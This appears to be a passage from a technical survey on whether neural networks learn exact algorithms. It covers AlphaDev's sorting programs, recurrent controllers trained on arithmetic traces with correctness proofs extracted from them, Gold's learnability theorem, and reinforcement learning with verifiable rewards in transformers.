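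AlphaDev builds a program in assembly language by adding one processor instruction at a time. Its network receives the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on how short or fast the program is. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev found a program of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program in the comparison. For four numbers, it matched the human program's 28 instructions, and for five it used 42 instead of 46.

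One saving replaces the minimum of A, B and C with the minimum of A and B in the standard program for three numbers. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the result is the same and takes one fewer instruction to calculate.

Anyone can check that the 17-instruction program is correct. It only copies and compares numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so a program that sorts one example of each will sort all of the roughly 10²⁹ possible inputs of three 32-bit numbers. Four numbers can be ordered in 75 ways, and five in 541. The check doesn't involve the network, so it would hold even if the network had found the program by luck.

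The choice of tests still matters. According to a classical theorem, a sorting network, which is a fixed series of compare-and-swap operations, sorts every list if it sorts all lists of zeros and ones. Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this is not true of assembly programs in general. Their counterexample is a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones, but not 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that testing only zeros and ones is enough for a restricted class of programs, which let them search for programs that sort up to eight numbers.

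Mankowitz and colleagues also reported that an exhaustive search had ruled out any program for sorting three numbers with fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) refuted this with a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program without loops or branches. The second looks up each number's destination in a small table in memory, so 17 may still be the minimum for programs that only copy and compare. In Neri's measurements, AlphaDev's program also took 6 to 29% longer than a straightforward C++ version, though neither result affects its correctness.

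Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found such programs by systematic search, without a neural network or any other form of learning. For a particular class of programs, they established the minimum length needed to sort four numbers. Their search ran on an ordinary laptop and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev.

AlphaDev's programs are correct on every input of the right size, but they don't generalise to longer lists. The program for three numbers sorts only lists of three, and the most flexible programs sort lists of one to five. Engineers translated several of them into C++ for LLVM's standard library, where conventional code divides a long list into short pieces and calls these routines to sort each piece.

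## Recurrent controllers trained on recorded steps, and proofs about what they learned

AlphaDev's programs are easy to check because they are short and run without the network. Papazov and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, wanted to make networks that carry out a procedure themselves similarly easy to check. They trained small recurrent controllers to add and multiply from traces, without any reward. They then extracted a table of rules from some of the controllers and proved that each table is correct for numbers of any length.

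### What a trace shows and what it hides

The controllers work on an unbounded grid with finitely many non-blank cells. At each step, a controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The two numbers start on one row with a plus sign between them, and only the sum may remain at the end. Digits with the same place value therefore start far apart, but the controller can store intermediate information on the grid, which the grid controllers of 2015 and 2016 could not do.

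For each task, the researchers hand-wrote a correct procedure, which they call the expert. The expert for binary addition has 11 states. It puts a marker below the last digit of the first number, then goes to the last digit of the second number and erases it. It takes that digit left to the marker and adds it to the digit above. If this produces a carry, the expert continues left, changing 1s to 0s, until it can write a 1. Then it moves the marker one column left and collects the next digit.

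The traces record the expert's readings and actions but not its state. The trace for 1 + 1 has 26 steps. Here are five of them, next to the same steps for 1 + 0.

| Step | 1 + 1: symbol read | 1 + 1: action | 1 + 0: symbol read | 1 + 0: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | erase, move down | 0 | erase, move down |
| 10 | blank | move left | blank | move left |
| 11 | blank | move left | blank | move left |
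| 12 | marker | move up | marker | move up |
| 13 | 1 | write 0, move left | 1 | write 1, move down |

At step 13 both traces contain the same reading but different actions. The difference comes from step 9, and the steps in between contain no sign of it. The traces don't show that the digit must be stored, so a network trained on them has to learn this. When the numbers have 5,000 digits, the network must store the digit for more than 5,000 steps.

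Traces provide weaker supervision than Reed and de Freitas's execution records, but they still give the correct action at every step of a known procedure.

### A controller made of matrices

Most of the controllers are differentiable finite-state transducers (DFSTs). A DFST has three matrices for each symbol x that it can read, and its hidden state h is a list of d numbers:

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁, ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁, m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁.

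A gives the new hidden state, B gives a score for each symbol the controller could write, and C gives a score for each move. The controller writes the symbol with the highest score and makes the move with the highest score.

A DFST with d numbers can represent any machine with d states. For the two-state carry machine, (1, 0) can stand for "carry 0" and (0, 1) for "carry 1". The next state depends on the kind of column as follows.

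| Column | Rows of A | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| creates a carry | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | both states become (0, 1) |
| passes the carry on | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | both states stay as they are |
| stops the carry | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | both states become (1, 0) |

The controller has to learn such matrices, or others that work equally well, from the traces alone. Training starts with every A set to leave the hidden state unchanged and every B and C at zero, then reduces the squared difference between the controller's scores and the expert's actions. It uses no curriculum.

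Like the affine networks that Chung and colleagues studied, a DFST trains quickly on long sequences but may be unable to correct its errors. While the controller carries a digit across blank cells, the matrix for "blank" has to keep "carrying 0" and "carrying 1" apart, so it can't shrink an error that shifts the state from one toward the other. But a DFST has no added term like the one that spoiled long sequences in Howe's networks.

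### Fifty million correct steps

The first version, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, was a November 2025 workshop paper. Its best controllers learned from 20 binary or 225 decimal traces and made no observed errors on sums of up to 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, the lengths at which the graphics processor ran out of memory. The researchers had not yet proved the controllers correct and relied on tests.

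A year later they used a more efficient test procedure and trained each DFST with nine schedules that differed in the number of updates and the length of the warm-up.

| Task | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Weights | Test length | Schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
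| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

A controller had to get ten random pairs of numbers right to pass, as well as every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4. There are four such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. A single wrong symbol or move counted as a failure. The longest addition trace in training had 70 steps, whereas adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps.

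That sum also contains the kind of carry that the Neural GPUs failed on, because adding the first digit starts a carry through all the remaining columns. But the expert's procedure makes other long carries easier. In 4545 + 5455, column addition passes one carry through every column, whereas the expert adds the second number one digit at a time, and each carry moves just one column before it meets a digit other than 9. Long carries arise only where the running total has a row of 9s, so repeated digits are a better test here than they would be for column addition.

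A test of ten random pairs can miss frequent errors, since a controller that fails on a quarter of random sums would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The search for the longest length a controller could handle also started at the maximum and stopped there if the controller passed, so the results cover sums of 5,000 digits but not every shorter length.

All nine binary adders passed the random part of the test, but four failed on repeated digits. Longer training did not reliably help. In a separate run, one DFST could add random numbers of 5,000 digits after 200,000 updates, but numbers with repeated digits only up to 2,630 digits. After another 100,000 updates, these limits had fallen to 1,258 and 1,062 digits, respectively. After 100,000 more, it passed both tests at 5,000 digits.

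Papazov and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network and a GRU on each of the binary tasks. All four networks passed at the same lengths as the DFSTs, from the same number of traces. The GRU trained on addition could add random 5,000-digit numbers after 500,000 updates, but needed 900,000 for numbers with repeated digits. The networks differed in size, starting weights and training data, so we can't rank the designs from these results, but they show that long-range accuracy doesn't require a DFST.

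Training on traces can't by itself explain the improvement over the 2015 results, because Zaremba's team also supplied the correct action at every step and their controllers still became less accurate on very long inputs. The newer controllers were much smaller and could write on the grid, but nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

### One controller that runs other programs

The most ambitious task was to simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single such machine can imitate any other if its input includes that machine's table.

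In this experiment, the grid contains the table of the machine to be imitated, with the machine's tape below. The expert has 15 states and uses three movable bookmarks. For each step of the imitated machine, the expert marks its place on the tape, jumps to the rules for the machine's current state, and finds the row for the symbol it has just read. It then uses the bookmarks to locate the rules for the next state, reads what to write and where to move, and jumps back to the tape to write and move.

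A DFST with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. In tests with 500 symbols, it made no errors on these five programs or on five new ones, including reversing and copying a string. The longest test took 15.3 million steps. One family of programs grew from 21 states in training to 2,001 in the test. All three DFSTs trained for 500,000 updates passed on all ten programs, while those trained for half as long failed on one or two.

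This looks like the fifth claim, competence beyond the trained task, but only in a limited sense. The controller has learned one procedure, following a table of rules, and needs no further training when the table changes. It can reverse a string because someone has written the instructions for reversal on the grid, but it can't work out how to reverse strings from examples.

### False controllers that match every trace

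For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller with 14 states that behaves exactly like the expert whenever the first number has at most three digits. The expert stays in a single state as it moves across the first number to the plus sign. The constructed controller counts the digits and stops if it reads a fourth, so it leaves the input 1111 + 1 unchanged.

There are 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, counting those with leading zeros. Even the traces of all 196 would give a learner no evidence against the false controller. A similar controller with 38 states multiplies correctly until the first number has six digits. Both controllers are examples of what He and Wu proved about learners that react to a count, and they closely resemble the chain of "right" states that the Facebook team drew for reversal in 2015.

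The researchers trained networks large enough to represent the false controller. They used a variant of the DFST in which each column of each matrix consists of probabilities that add up to 1, and gave it at least twice as many hidden numbers as the expert has states. They trained six of these networks for each binary task, and five of the six still passed the long tests in each task. Something in the training favours rules that keep working, but the researchers don't know what.

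One possible explanation is how the controller is initialized. If every symbol initially leaves the hidden state unchanged, training starts closer to a controller that stays in one state while it crosses a number than to one that counts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary recurrent network for addition started from random recurrent weights and also passed.

### No general rule for how long to test

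For transducers that only read a string from left to right, testing up to a certain length can settle the matter. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) cites the classical result that if two machines with n and n′ states ever differ, they differ on some string of at most n + n′ − 1 symbols. Strings of up to 21 columns are therefore enough to compare the two-state carry machine with a 20-state candidate.

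The bound is useless in practice for a neural network, because a hidden state of 11 numbers with 32 bits each can take up to 2³⁵², or about 10¹⁰⁶, values, and each counts as a state.

Papazov and colleagues proved that, for controllers that write on an unbounded grid, no general method can take any two controllers and give a length L such that agreement on all inputs of length up to L guarantees agreement on all inputs. Suppose such a method existed. For any Turing machine and any input to it, we could build two controllers that work as follows.

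1. Given a string of k symbols, both controllers simulate the first k steps of the Turing machine, with identical moves on the grid.
2. If the machine has not halted by then, both finish in the same way.
3. If it has halted, they finish in different ways.

The two controllers agree on every input if and only if the machine never halts. Anyone who knew L could find out whether the machine ever halts by running both controllers on all inputs up to length L. Turing proved that no method can decide this for all machines, so the method for finding L can't exist.

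This is a statement about all pairs of controllers. It may still be easy to prove that a particular pair always agrees, and the researchers did this next.

### From hidden states to a table of rules

They first had to reduce a trained network to something small enough to reason about. They ran the network on its own, on 100 inputs for binary addition, and recorded every hidden state along with what the network read and did. They then grouped the hidden states.

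1. Connect any two hidden states whose distance is at most ε. Each connected group becomes one state of a new machine.
2. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, merge those others.
3. If two members of a group act differently on the same symbol, the groups are too coarse. Halve ε and start again.
4. Once there are no conflicts, merge the states that behave identically in every recorded respect.

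The procedure doesn't use the expert's states. The table compares the machines it produced with the experts, and the state counts for both include the stopping state.

| Task | States of the expert | States extracted | Runs after which nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 4 of 100 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 143 of 250 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 42 of 100 |
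| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 1,870 of 2,000 |
| Turing-machine simulation | 15 | 44 | 23 of 100 |

The extracted machines are larger because the networks use separate states in places where the experts use one. The binary adder has one state for the first digit of the input and another for all later digits of the first number, while the expert uses the same state for both. The adder would fail on long inputs if it needed a new state for every digit, but it stops adding them once it is past the first digit.

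The variant with probabilities allows a more direct method. The researchers continued training with a growing penalty on Σ(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²), where the pᵢ are the probabilities in one column and the outer sum runs over columns. The penalty is zero when each column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They then took the largest entry in each column as the rule, which gave a binary adder with 17 states. They couldn't use this method for decimal arithmetic because the variant couldn't fit its training data there.

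### A proof for numbers of any length

To prove that the 22-state machine adds correctly, Papazov and colleagues divided the expert's work into 27 phases, such as "carrying a 1 across blank cells" and "passing a carry to the left". For each phase they listed the expert's state, the matching state or states of the extracted machine, and every symbol that can appear.

In the phase of carrying a 1 across blanks, for example, the expert is in state 5 and the extracted machine is in state 9. If they read a blank, both leave it unchanged, move left and stay in this phase. If they read the marker, both leave it unchanged, move up and enter the phase of adding a 1. Checking all the phases takes 50 comparisons. If the two machines start on identical grids and take identical actions, their grids remain identical, so by induction they agree at every later step.

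The argument also needs a guarantee that no other situations can come up, however long the numbers are. The proof supplies one by describing the grid after the expert has processed k digits of the second number, b₀ to bₖ₋₁. The running total is then

first number + Σ bⱼ · 2ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

the only symbol on the lower row is the marker, one column further left than in the round before, and the rest of the second number is untouched. One more round turns this description for k into the same description for k + 1. After the last digit, the total is the sum, and the expert clears away its marks.

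There are eight such proofs, five for the machines in the table and three for machines from the variant with probabilities. The largest, for decimal multiplication, takes 1,509 comparisons. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs, the researchers checked them, and published programs verify the finite comparisons. Cai and colleagues' proof for sorting had also covered every possible input with a finite check, but it relied on clearing the hidden state at each call.

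The arithmetic proofs allow numbers of different lengths and leading zeros. One of the two proofs about Turing-machine simulation excludes empty inputs, because the extracted machine has no rule for a blank in its first step and would fail on them.

### What carries the proof back to the network

So far, the third and fourth of the five claims hold for the extracted machines, which are correct on every valid input and follow the intended procedure step by step. The claims may not hold for the networks, because an untested input could put a network into a hidden state that fits none of the groups.

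For the first extraction method, the missing assumption is that no further run of the network, of any length, would change the extracted machine. The evidence for this is that the machine stopped changing as the researchers added runs. This evidence is good for binary addition, where the machine did not change in the last 96 of 100 runs, but weaker for decimal multiplication, where it was still changing shortly before the end.

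For the variant with probabilities, the assumption takes the form of an inequality:

ε + 2ρ < μ.

Here ε is the largest distance between the hidden state and the exact state it should represent (unrelated to the distance used for grouping), ρ is the largest rounding error in a score, and μ is the smallest lead of the correct action over any other. If correct actions have probabilities of at least 0.99 and the others of at most 0.01, then μ is at least 0.98, which leaves a lot of room for error. But ε is difficult to bound, because the bound has to hold for every input and every length.

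After the additional training, the largest entry in every column of the binary adder was within about 10⁻⁷ of 1, but even an error this small can accumulate over many steps. If the network lost that share of the correct state at each of 50 million steps and recovered none of it, less than 1% would remain. Rounding the entries to exactly 0 and 1 would remove this error, but the network would then just be the extracted machine written as matrices.

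The first method needs only a controller's hidden states and actions, so it would also be a good way to test the five successful LSTMs of 2016.

### What Gold's theorem rules out

Papazov and colleagues prefer traces to rewards for a theoretical reason. They use a theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967 to argue that inputs and correct outputs are not enough for exact learning in general, and that a reward for correct output isn't enough either, at least without a helpful curriculum. They apply this argument to Zaremba and Sutskever's 2015 tape controller.

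In Gold's setting, a learner receives a sequence of examples, each an input with its correct output, and every input eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a program as its current guess. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct program, even if it cannot detect when it has reached that point. Gold proved that no learner succeeds on all computable functions.

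For any given learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner fails to learn. The function starts by outputting 0 for each input. Because the function that is always 0 is computable, a learner that can handle every computable function must eventually guess a program that predicts 0 for some input it hasn't seen. The constructed function outputs 1 for that input, which makes the guess wrong. It then outputs 0s until the learner predicts another 0 for an unseen input, and the process repeats. The resulting function is computable because the learner is an algorithm that can be run during the construction, yet the learner keeps making wrong guesses about it forever.

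Addition, by contrast, is fixed before the learner starts. The theorem does not apply to a single known function, since a learner that always names a correct addition program succeeds without looking at the examples. It is more reasonable to require the learner to pick out addition from a large family of functions, which is possible for many families. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's method, identification by enumeration, in which the learner goes through a list of programs and names the first one that agrees with all the examples so far. This works for any family that one can list as programs that always finish.

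| Family of functions | Can one learner handle all of them from inputs and outputs? |
|---|---|
| All computable functions | No (Gold, 1967) |
| Primitive recursive functions, which need only loops of a length known in advance | Yes (Zeugmann and Zilles) |
| Functions computable in polynomial time | Yes (Papazov and Flammarion) |
| Finite-state transducers | Yes, from a moderate amount of well-chosen data (Gold, 1978) |

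Addition belongs to the first three families in any format. Column addition, with the digits aligned and the ones column first, also belongs to the last and smallest family. Papazov and colleagues accept this point in an appendix, where they write that Gold's results "do not prohibit learning a particular arithmetic algorithm".

Traces do make a difference for the family of all computable functions. The part of a Turing machine that chooses each step is a finite-state transducer, which reads symbols from the tape and outputs symbols and moves. A trace records all of these inputs and outputs, so learning any computable function from traces comes down to learning a transducer from that record. Papazov and Flammarion proved that this is possible in Gold's sense. They also proved that no computable formula based on the machine's size gives an amount of trace data that will be enough.

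They also found that a learner needs much less information than a trace provides. It can identify every computable function if each example comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps the calculation takes. The environments with rewards usually contain such a limit, because they end attempts that take too long.

A reward gives less information than a correct output, but in principle even a pass-or-fail reward is enough to learn addition. Suppose a learner on the 2016 grid receives 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for anything else. It goes through all finite-state controllers in order of size, using each until it fails a problem. If every problem keeps coming up, each wrong controller eventually fails. Some controller adds correctly, so the learner eventually reaches one that never fails and keeps it.

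Nobody could carry this out, because there are too many controllers. In base 3, eight states are enough, and in each state the controller can read one of three digits or a blank. Its table therefore has 32 entries, each with 16 possible actions and eight possible next states, which gives about 10⁶⁷ controllers of this size. The networks of 2016 had at most 20 million attempts. Their difficulty was the search, which Gold's theorem does not address.

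## Transformers rewarded only for the final answer

The LSTMs of 2016 started learning addition from random weights. A modern language model starts from a much better position because it has already trained on a vast amount of text, including worked solutions. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. This is episodic reward without the partial credit that helped in 2016.

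The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts their mean reward from each attempt's reward, as UREX did. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Written steps as a working record

Transformers write their output one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) explains that a recurrent network passes its hidden state forward through time, whereas a transformer passes it only upward through its layers. A transformer can look back at all the earlier text, but it computes each new token with the same fixed number of layers. To do a calculation with more successive steps than it has layers, it has to write intermediate results and read them back as input.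 *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) describes this as turning the hidden state into text and back, which approximates the recurrence the transformer lacks.

The written record grows as the model writes, whereas an LSTM's hidden state has a fixed size. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a recurrent network needs a hidden state that grows almost in proportion to the input to write out solutions to certain arithmetic and equation problems in a given format. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) points out that a long record may eventually exceed the available memory, and the model then has to select what to discard, as a recurrent network does.

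Small deviations also can't build up in written steps as they can in a hidden state, because a written "carry 1" is the same token after a thousand columns as after one. The model can still write the wrong token or attend to the wrong position, and a longer record has more positions to choose from.

Training on reward works differently for memory held in a hidden state than for memory written out as tokens. Backpropagation could adjust how the 2016 LSTM stored the carry, because the hidden state varies smoothly with the weights. A transformer that writes down its carries chooses each one as a separate action, and the only evidence of which choices were good is a single reward at the end.

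### Parity and the rare long answers

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), using parity, the two-state task that van Rossem and Saxe had given to recurrent networks. Each input had 50 random bits. In 25% of the training examples, the answer gave the parity after every bit (50 symbols). In the other 75%, it gave only the final parity.

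They first trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in such examples. After 50,000 updates of 256 examples each, it was right only about half the time when it chose the most likely symbol at each step, and its answers were one symbol long. They then rewarded it for a correct final symbol. After relatively few further examples, its accuracy rose to 100% and its answers grew to 50 symbols.

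The network had learned the long method before it received any reward. When the researchers sampled from its probabilities, it wrote long answers 25% of the time, and these were correct. The other 75% were short answers, which were no better than random guesses because computing the parity of 50 bits in one step is extremely hard to learn. Its overall accuracy was 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%.

Choosing the most likely symbol hid this ability. Let p be the share of long answers. A long answer always begins with the first bit, and half of the short answers consist of that same symbol, so the first bit is always the most likely opening. The network then continues if long answers are more common than short answers that match the first bit, which requires p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Below one third, it writes the first bit and stops. The transformers changed their behaviour at about this value.

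Reward raises p because long answers are always correct and short ones only half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct answers, the share of long ones becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

which doubles the odds of a long answer.

| Rounds of training on correct answers | Long answers, starting from 25% | Long answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
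| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 7% |
| 6 | 96% | 39% |

In this idealised calculation, the share of long answers passes one third after one round if it starts at 25%, and after six rounds if it starts at 1%. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simpler, linear model. Their proof assumes a reward that checks all the intermediate parities in a long answer, which is more informative than the reward in the main experiment.

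Reward could amplify the procedure here only because the training examples contained it in full. When the researchers introduced the reward too early, the answers became longer without becoming reliably correct. They found the same dependence with multiplication. When 25% of the training examples for five-digit numbers included worked solutions, accuracy rose from about 0 to nearly 100% after the switch to reward. For seven-digit numbers with 10% worked solutions, none of three networks learned the long method before the switch, and reward could not help. The parity tests used 50-bit inputs, the same length as in training, so they are evidence of correctness only at that length.

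Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, behaved similarly at first. The researchers trained it on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reward, it quickly became as accurate as a model trained on worked solutions alone. It then kept improving, and its solutions stopped resembling the worked ones. The researchers think it was drawing on its pretraining.

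### Following a chain when some starts are easy

The parity network had seen complete solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a slight preference for the right kind of step. The task has 2n points arranged in two separate chains. The input lists all the links (such as "7 leads to 3") in any order and then gives a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and receives a reward of 1 if this is the end of the chain it started on.

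Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer immediately, so it has to write intermediate steps, but they don't have to be the obvious ones. A model that mostly steps backwards, only occasionally steps forwards, and hardly ever switches chains also reaches the right answer and gets the same reward as one that takes the obvious steps, though its walk can be arbitrarily long.

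Ran-Milo and colleagues proved how training changes a simplified one-layer transformer. Their proof requires that, at the start of training, the model is more likely to step forward than backward and sometimes switches chains.

- If a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, the model learns to step forward almost every time. The training time grows as the square of the chain length, and the result holds for every starting point, including those further from the end than any in training.
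- If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost the same for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

A hypothetical example shows why easy starts matter. Suppose the model takes the right step 80% of the time, and any mistake turns the final result into a coin flip. From three steps away, it gets every step right in about half of its attempts, so the reward depends heavily on how it moved. From 50 steps away, it gets every step right about once in 70,000 attempts, and almost all of the reward is noise. The 2016 networks had the same problem with long sums, and using short sums and partial credit helped them in the same way.

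The positive theorem has a further condition that rules out training examples of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues consider it a by-product of their proof, and their experiments succeeded without it. The theorem also concerns single steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 50 steps only about 60% of the time, so longer chains need more precise steps and more training. The number of points is fixed in advance, so the result does not extend to chains longer than n.

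The theorem does address the fourth of the five claims, which concerns the procedure. The reward does not penalise long walks, yet training arrives at the direct route, probably because every detour adds steps at which the model could slip into the other chain. In the 2016 binary search task, counting through the positions carried no such risk, and the networks did it even though they were rewarded for speed.

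The researchers then tested two language models on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The hardest problems had a complexity of 15 for the first model and 20 for the second, which had already trained on worked solutions to simpler problems of this kind.

| Problems used in training with reward | Accuracy at complexity 15, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy at complexity 20, specially pretrained model |
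|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Up to level 10 or 17, respectively | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Training only on easier problems worked far better than training on the test problems themselves, but training only on extremely easy problems failed. In a version where the variables formed a single chain, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as using the efficient method, tracing the chain back and then calculating forwards.

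### A family of programs the model could not write

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the starting model had no observed success. Their collection of programming problems, DELTA, includes a text version of Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The model writes a small program that removes colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. The programming language is new, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

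In the HAS family, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A finite automaton can do this by remembering how much of the pattern it has just read. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, the model made no progress, because every attempt scored zero. So the researchers first rewarded the fraction of tests passed. This reward rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole family of test problems.

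Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in total. At a success rate of one in a thousand, most updates would include one correct program or none. Partial credit therefore only had to make full solutions common enough for the other reward to reinforce them.

The same method failed on PREPEND, a harder family, where partial credit rose a little but no program passed all the tests. Training on other families first could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target family. Problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model for HAS, while about equally difficult problems that treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers did not.

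### What carried over to other tasks

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different part of DELTA, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing objects. They trained the model on the basic level of six families, such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. Since it could already solve a few of these, they used all-or-nothing reward from the start.

| Test | Programs that passed all tests |
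|---|---|
| New problems at the trained level | 70–85% |
| Easy, one level above training | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Combinations such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | near 0% |

The model combined skills well, probably because a program for a moving box with gravity can join two pieces of code that the model can already write. The near-zero result for new kinds of motion is the clearest limit on the fifth claim, competence beyond the trained task.

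Transfer can also extend the range of lengths a network can handle. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with supervision to add numbers written lowest digit first. Networks trained only on sums of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When the researchers also trained networks on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as subtraction or adding each column without carries, the best ones could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on an unrelated task of the same length, copying the first number, didn't help. Results varied widely among five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy remained low beyond 32 digits, so training on the related tasks had extended the networks' range without teaching them a rule that works for every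 length.

When addition and the related task shared this range, they also tended to rely on the same parts of the network. Other studies have examined how language models add internally, and most have found something unlike column addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small transformer that adds by placing numbers on circles and combining their rotations, like a clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and identified 28 neurons that contribute to it. To find the month five months after October, the model first computes 10 + 5 = 15 in base 10 and then converts 15 to March. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that large pretrained models use rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers, and that their behaviour doesn't fit a carry that moves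 from right to left. The paper's own small transformer, trained on multiplication in a suitable format, does represent the carry explicitly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also infers a carry in language models, from digits that are wrong by exactly one. This inference assumes that the model added the column's two digits correctly, which the researchers checked separately.

### Whether reward creates procedures or selects them

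In a widely discussed 2025 result, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR do better than their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. This suggests that reward makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this interpretation by looking at the model's internal representations, concluding that reward changes the distribution of final outputs but not how the model represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

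Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that changing about 4% of a model's tokens reproduced most of the accuracy gain from training with reward. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely one. This raised accuracy to 18.4%.

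| Change to the starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Force the first word to be "Alright", as in the trained model | 13.2% |
| Same first word, then its own most likely token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model throughout | 19.3% |

These figures partly support both views. Nearly all the text came from the starting model, which fits the idea of selection. But the starting model would not have made the decisive choices on its own, and a method that only strengthened its existing tendencies did not consistently improve results on these problems. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so reward had removed some useful variety.

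The case for creation rests on results like those for HAS and on *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues rewarded models for single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. A model that gets each operation right 30% of the time completes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 70% per operation, this rises to 17%. After training only on single operations, the models could solve long expressions they had never solved before, and their accuracy on single operations predicted this well. Some individual skills got worse at the same time. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because they count a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail.

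The conclusion depends heavily on that definition. A model with a 0.2% chance per attempt will fail 128 times in a row about three times in four, but it would probably succeed within 1,000 attempts. The same caution applies to HAS. If 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems all failed, the average success rate was probably below one in 4,000, but it may not be zero. The two views differ mainly on how rare a solution must be before finding it counts as creating it, and less on what happens in training.

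The three main experiments differ in how much of the solution the model had before it was trained with reward. The parity network had a complete procedure and needed only to use it more often. The chain-following model had a weak preference for the right step and learned to repeat it. In the HAS experiment, the model could write programs, but none of its observed attempts contained a working solution. The LSTMs of 2016 are stronger evidence that reward can create an algorithm, because they had no pretraining that could have given them a way of adding, though their task was far smaller.

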